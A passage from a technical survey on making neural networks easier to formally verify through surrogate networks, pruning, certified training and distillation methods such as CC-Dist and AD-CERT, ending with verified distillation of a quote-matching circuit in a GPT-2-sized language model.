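People who use the surrogate itself don't have to transfer its certificate to the original network. For example, the certificate for g(x) = 2.5 − 2·ReLU(x1) did not carry over to the small network in one step, but it is valid for g. Even interval propagation finds g's exact lowest margin of 0.5, because ReLU(x1) lies between 0 and 1.

The value of replacing the network then depends on how much accuracy the surrogate loses and whether it is easier to verify than the original. Training the surrogate to imitate the network doesn't guarantee that it will be easier to verify or nearly as accurate.

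### Early work with smaller networks

*Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (Shriver, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the tool R4V. The user specifies which layers to drop or shrink, and R4V trains the new network to reproduce the original's outputs. If the new network passes verification and is accurate enough, it replaces the original.

One test used DAVE-2, a network with 82,669 neurons that computes a steering angle from a camera image. Each of ten properties required the angle to stay within 10 degrees of the recorded one when every pixel value could change by up to 2. Neurify, a leading verifier at the time, returned "unknown" for all ten, after an average of 5.6 hours each. After R4V removed five layers, Neurify proved all ten in an average of 41 minutes.

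Results were weaker for DroNet, a drone controller with over 475,000 neurons. The verifier ERAN could not handle DroNet's residual connections, so R4V removed them along with several layers. ERAN then proved 8 of 20 properties. The other 12 are undecided because the version of ERAN used is incomplete, although Shriver and colleagues count them as false. A second verifier, Planet, settled only 3 of the 20 within a day per property, even after R4V had shrunk the input to 10 × 10 pixels.

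Shriver and colleagues also looked for a version of DAVE-2 that was both accurate and quick to verify. In the table, the error is the mean squared difference between the student's steering angles and the original network's. The original network's error against the recorded angles was 0.008.

| Layers removed | Neurons | Error | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82,669 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
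| Two fully connected | 81,405 | 0.003 | 10 of 10 |
| Two convolutional | 77,933 | 0.005 | 6 of 10 |
| Four convolutional | 56,621 | 0.008 | 10 of 10 |
| All but one | 11 | 0.062 | 10 of 10 |

Removing 1.5% of the neurons raised the number of proofs from zero to ten, but removing nearly four times as many from other layers left four properties unsettled. Neuron count is therefore a poor predictor of how hard a student is to verify.

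In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020) pruned networks before verifying them. They either deleted whole neurons or set individual weights to zero, then retrained the network to recover accuracy. They tested fully connected networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Without pruning, complete verifiers rarely settled a problem on a network of 896 neurons within ten minutes. Deleting neurons helped every verifier, and with some settings a verifier settled every problem. Deleting weights helped only on small networks with about 90% of their weights removed, probably because a neuron with fewer weights still has a ReLU that the verifier may have to split.

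### Easier to verify at the same size

In *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems*, Fan, Huang and colleagues used a controller for a simulated car to show that a student can be easier to verify without being smaller than its teacher. Both networks have two hidden layers of 20 units. Training reduces both the student's error relative to the teacher and its Lipschitz bound, computed as the product of the layer norms. When the gradients of these two objectives broadly agree, each step follows the direction halfway between them. When they conflict, the step improves one objective in a direction that should leave the other roughly unchanged.

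The car must reach a target region at step 40 without hitting a wall or an obstacle. The verifier ReachNN encloses all the positions the car could be in at each step.

| Network | Lipschitz bound | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 244.3 | Unknown, stopped at step 15 | 13 hours |
| First student | 100.0 | Unknown, stopped at step 34 | 3.8 hours |
| Second student | 13.1 | Proved | 1.3 hours |

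The second student is easier to verify partly because it drives differently from the original, turning more slowly and passing closer to the obstacle. A low Lipschitz bound also doesn't help every verifier. ReachNN uses the bound directly to estimate its error, but Verisig failed on every version of the controller it was given, even one with a bound of 17.1. On a simpler task, Sherlock took 6 seconds whatever the bound.

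### Certified training

Certified training makes verifiability part of the training objective, as large-spread training does for tree ensembles. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, which equals ln(1 + Σ e^(−m_j)), where m_j is the correct class's lead over wrong class j. Ideally, training would minimise the highest loss anywhere in the perturbation set, but computing that loss is as hard as verification. There are two standard approximations:

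- Adversarial training uses the loss at an input that an attack such as PGD has found, which gives a lower bound on the highest loss.
- Interval training replaces each lead with its lower bound from interval propagation, which gives an upper bound on the highest loss.

For the small network, treated as a two-class problem, the true highest loss is ln(1 + e^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.47. The PGD search that gets stuck in the left triangle gives 0.08, and intervals give 1.70.

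Training can lower the interval loss without removing any neurons. Suppose the small network changed to 2.5 − ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1), which is g written with two units. Both units are still unstable, but the interval loss falls to 0.47. This value is exact because both units reach their maximum at once, as interval propagation assumes.

Networks trained purely on intervals are easy to verify but inaccurate. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) gives the best published figures for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 as 68.1% accuracy and 56.2% certified accuracy. Training with tighter, CROWN-based bounds did slightly worse, at 67.6% and 54.0%. Melis and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes the weaker results of tighter bounds to discontinuities, which make the loss harder to minimise.

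Recent methods therefore mix the two approximations. MTL-IBP minimises

(1 − α) × adversarial loss + α × interval loss.

CC-IBP instead mixes the leads from the attack with those from the intervals, then computes a single loss. MTL-IBP reached 78.8% accuracy and 64.4% certified accuracy in the same setting. The mixed loss is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the highest loss, but the certificates remain valid because a sound verifier checks the finished network.

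### CC-Dist: imitating the teacher's features

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certifiably trained ones, but verifiers can prove little about their robustness. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, uses an adversarially trained network as the teacher for a certifiably trained student. Both have the same seven-layer convolutional architecture.

The student imitates the teacher's features, which are the outputs of the last hidden layer. For feature i, let t_i be the teacher's value on the unaltered image and a_i the student's value on an attacked image. Let l_i and u_i be the student's interval bounds. CC-Dist moves these bounds towards a_i:

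- p_i = (1 − α)·a_i + α·l_i
- q_i = (1 − α)·a_i + α·u_i

It then penalises the distance from t_i to whichever end is further away:

loss = CC-IBP loss + β · Σ max((p_i − t_i)², (q_i − t_i)²).

The weight β is 5 divided by the number of features, and α is the same as in the CC-IBP loss. Suppose the teacher's value is 1, the student's value under attack is 0.8, and the interval runs from 0 to 3. With α = 0.01, the adjusted range is 0.792 to 0.822 and the penalty is 0.04. With α = 0.5, the range is 0.4 to 1.9 and the penalty is 0.81. A small α mainly trains the student to match the teacher under attack, while a large α also trains it to narrow its intervals. On CIFAR-10, De Palma used α = 0.01 at ε = 2/255 and α = 0.5 at ε = 8/255.

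### AD-CERT: imitating the teacher's probabilities

AD-CERT, the method by Melis and colleagues, distils the teacher's class probabilities instead of its features. It uses the same kind of network and an adversarially trained teacher. Its loss is

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on x, student on x′) + α · interval loss,

where x is the unaltered image and x′ is the attacked one. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The interval term does not involve the teacher.

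The teacher's probabilities give the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct class and 0.05 to another, the first term of the loss is lowest when the student's logit for the correct class exceeds its logit for the other by ln(0.9/0.05) ≈ 2.9. In ordinary adversarial training, a larger gap always lowers the loss. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother.

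Distillation must include running the student on attacked images. Melis and colleagues tested distillation without the interval term on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. A student trained to match the teacher only on unaltered images was more accurate than the teacher (89.9% against 88.7%), but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 30.7%, against the teacher's 72.4%. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities on attacked images reached 73.6% under AutoAttack.

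The next table gives accuracy followed by certified accuracy, both as percentages. The second column shows results for the ReLU network that had the highest certified accuracy before either method.

| Dataset and ε | Best earlier network | CC-Dist | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.8 / 64.4 | 81.6 / 64.6 | 79.2 / 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 53.7 / 35.8 |
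| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 36.0 / 27.7 | 43.8 / 27.9 | 40.1 / 28.2 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 22.7 / 13.3 | 28.2 / 14.0 | – |

The gains in certified accuracy are all below one percentage point. On MNIST, AD-CERT improved on the best earlier results by at most 0.03 points. The gains in ordinary accuracy are larger, but distillation accounts for only part of them. On TinyImageNet, CC-Dist beat the earlier network by 7.8 points. De Palma's CC-IBP network, trained without a teacher, reached 41.3% accuracy after better tuning, so distillation contributed only 2.5 of those points.

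Some of the smaller differences may be noise. De Palma tuned the settings on the same images used for the final results, which is common practice in this field. In four repeated runs on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, average certified accuracy was 34.9% both with and without distillation, though distillation raised ordinary accuracy from 54.1% to 55.2%. At ε = 2/255, distillation still improved certified accuracy, from 63.4% to 64.5%. AD-CERT averaged 35.8% over three runs at ε = 8/255, against 35.1% for MTL-IBP, but the MTL-IBP runs varied by more than this difference.

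Melis and colleagues also retrained CC-Dist with their own teachers and software. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, it certified 59.8% of images, compared with 65.2% for AD-CERT. De Palma originally reported 64.6% for CC-Dist, so much of this gap probably comes from the teacher and the tuning. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap.

At ε = 8/255, both methods still trail SortNet, a different architecture whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 by design. SortNet certifies 40.4% of images at this radius and is 54.8% accurate.

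Vaishnavi and co-workers had already applied distillation to randomised smoothing in 2022, proposing a loss to transfer a teacher's probabilistic robustness to a student. De Palma describes this loss as the student's cross-entropy plus a penalty on the difference between the two models' class probabilities, both computed on images with Gaussian noise.

### Where the verifiability comes from

The next table compares the CC-Dist students with their teachers, listing the teacher's figure first. The certified figures cover only the first 500 test images because verifying the teachers takes so long.

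| Dataset and ε | Accuracy (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.2 → 81.6 | 73.3 → 70.7 | 1.2 → 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.2 → 55.1 | 41.6 → 36.8 | 0.0 → 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.2 → 43.8 | 34.2 → 32.3 | 17.4 → 32.6 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 40.3 → 28.2 | 25.3 → 17.9 | 0.0 → 5.6 |

The student is much easier to verify than the teacher, probably because interval training narrows the range of each neuron's input, which leaves fewer neurons unstable and tightens the bounds on the rest. Size cannot explain the difference, since both networks have the same number of neurons. Neither paper reports how many neurons are unstable, although Melis and colleagues used the proportion to help choose α.

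Zhong and colleagues removed only stable neurons and got a modest speed-up, which supports this explanation. The effect of adding unstable neurons with ReluSplitter also supports it.

Distillation made the students slightly harder to verify. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, adding it to CC-IBP raised the interval loss from 27.5 to 29.1 and the estimated time to verify the test set from 20 to 30 hours. The interval loss makes the student verifiable, while the teacher mainly helps it stay accurate.

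A more accurate teacher does not always produce a better student. On TinyImageNet, De Palma replaced the usual teacher, which was 47.2% accurate, with a residual network that was 50.9% accurate. The student's accuracy fell from 44.1% to 43.0%, and its certified accuracy fell from 27.4% to 26.1%. The residual network had trained for fewer epochs, so longer training might change this result.

### Replacing part of a language model

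A surrogate can also replace one component of a network. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, did this in a language model the size of GPT-2 small, an early model from OpenAI. The task was to close a quotation with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The method, called verified distillation, works on the circuit for this task, meaning the small part of the model that carries it out:

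1. Replace operations that are hard for a solver to encode. Piecewise-linear functions take the place of softmax and the usual activation function, and further training removes the normalisation layers.
2. Replace the circuit's attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, with short programs that select positions by fixed rules.
3. Freeze the rest of the model and train only the weights that carry the programs' results into it.

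The final circuit has three connections, which link the input embedding, one layer of ordinary neurons, one program and the output. Somani verified it on 1,280 fixed prompts in 67 seconds. The circuit chose the correct mark every time, and its choice stayed the same under any change of up to 0.01 in each coordinate of the final internal vector. Running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would establish the first result. The second needs a proof because it covers infinitely many perturbations, though these change an internal vector rather than the text.

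The changes made the model somewhat worse at predicting text. Perplexity rose from about 23.0 for a comparable standard model to 24.7 after the first step and 25.6 at the end, an 11% increase overall.

The proof covers only the circuit, not the whole model. With the program heads disabled, the model still chose the correct mark for 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it can also produce the answer in a way the proof does not cover. The circuit also fails on an input that a solver found outside the 1,280 prompts.

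Somani considers this stronger than checking an external surrogate, because the verified program is part of the model that runs. With an external surrogate, the proof covers only the surrogate or a finite table of the network's answers. In one test, a program agreed with a quote-tracking circuit on every example used to fit or select it, but a solver then found a three-token input for which the circuit chose a single quote and the program chose a double quote. Somani still sees external surrogates as useful when changing the model is undesirable, or when testing an explanation before changing the model.

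### Is the loss of accuracy too high?

The certifiable CIFAR-10 students are less accurate than their teachers, both on ordinary images and under attack. One could therefore argue that the certificate does not justify the loss of accuracy.

The loss of accuracy varies widely between tasks, and the objection is weak for MNIST and DAVE-2. On MNIST, AD-CERT students lost 0.2 percentage points of accuracy at ε = 0.1 and 0.6 at ε = 0.3, and obtained certificates for 98.5% and 94.0% of images respectively. On DAVE-2, the student with two fully connected layers removed had outputs closer to the original network's than the original's were to the recorded steering angles.

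The case for keeping the teacher is much stronger for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, where the CC-Dist student loses 23 points of accuracy and has certificates for only about 36% of images. If most inputs will be ordinary images, the teacher is the better choice.

Distillation reduces this loss of accuracy but does not remove it. The table shows how many percentage points less accurate De Palma's certifiable networks were than the teacher.

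| Dataset and ε | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 8.7 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 23.7 | 23.0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 14.4 | 12.1 |

CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 is a closer case. AutoAttack fails on 73.3% of images for the teacher and 70.7% for the student. If AutoAttack finds nearly every adversarial example, the teacher is more robust, and replacing it with the student reduces robustness as well as accuracy. But the verifier could confirm the teacher's robustness on only about 1% of the images it checked, so a stronger attack might lower the teacher's 73.3% considerably. If the verifier is sound, no attack within the same ε can lower the student's figure below its certified 64.6%.
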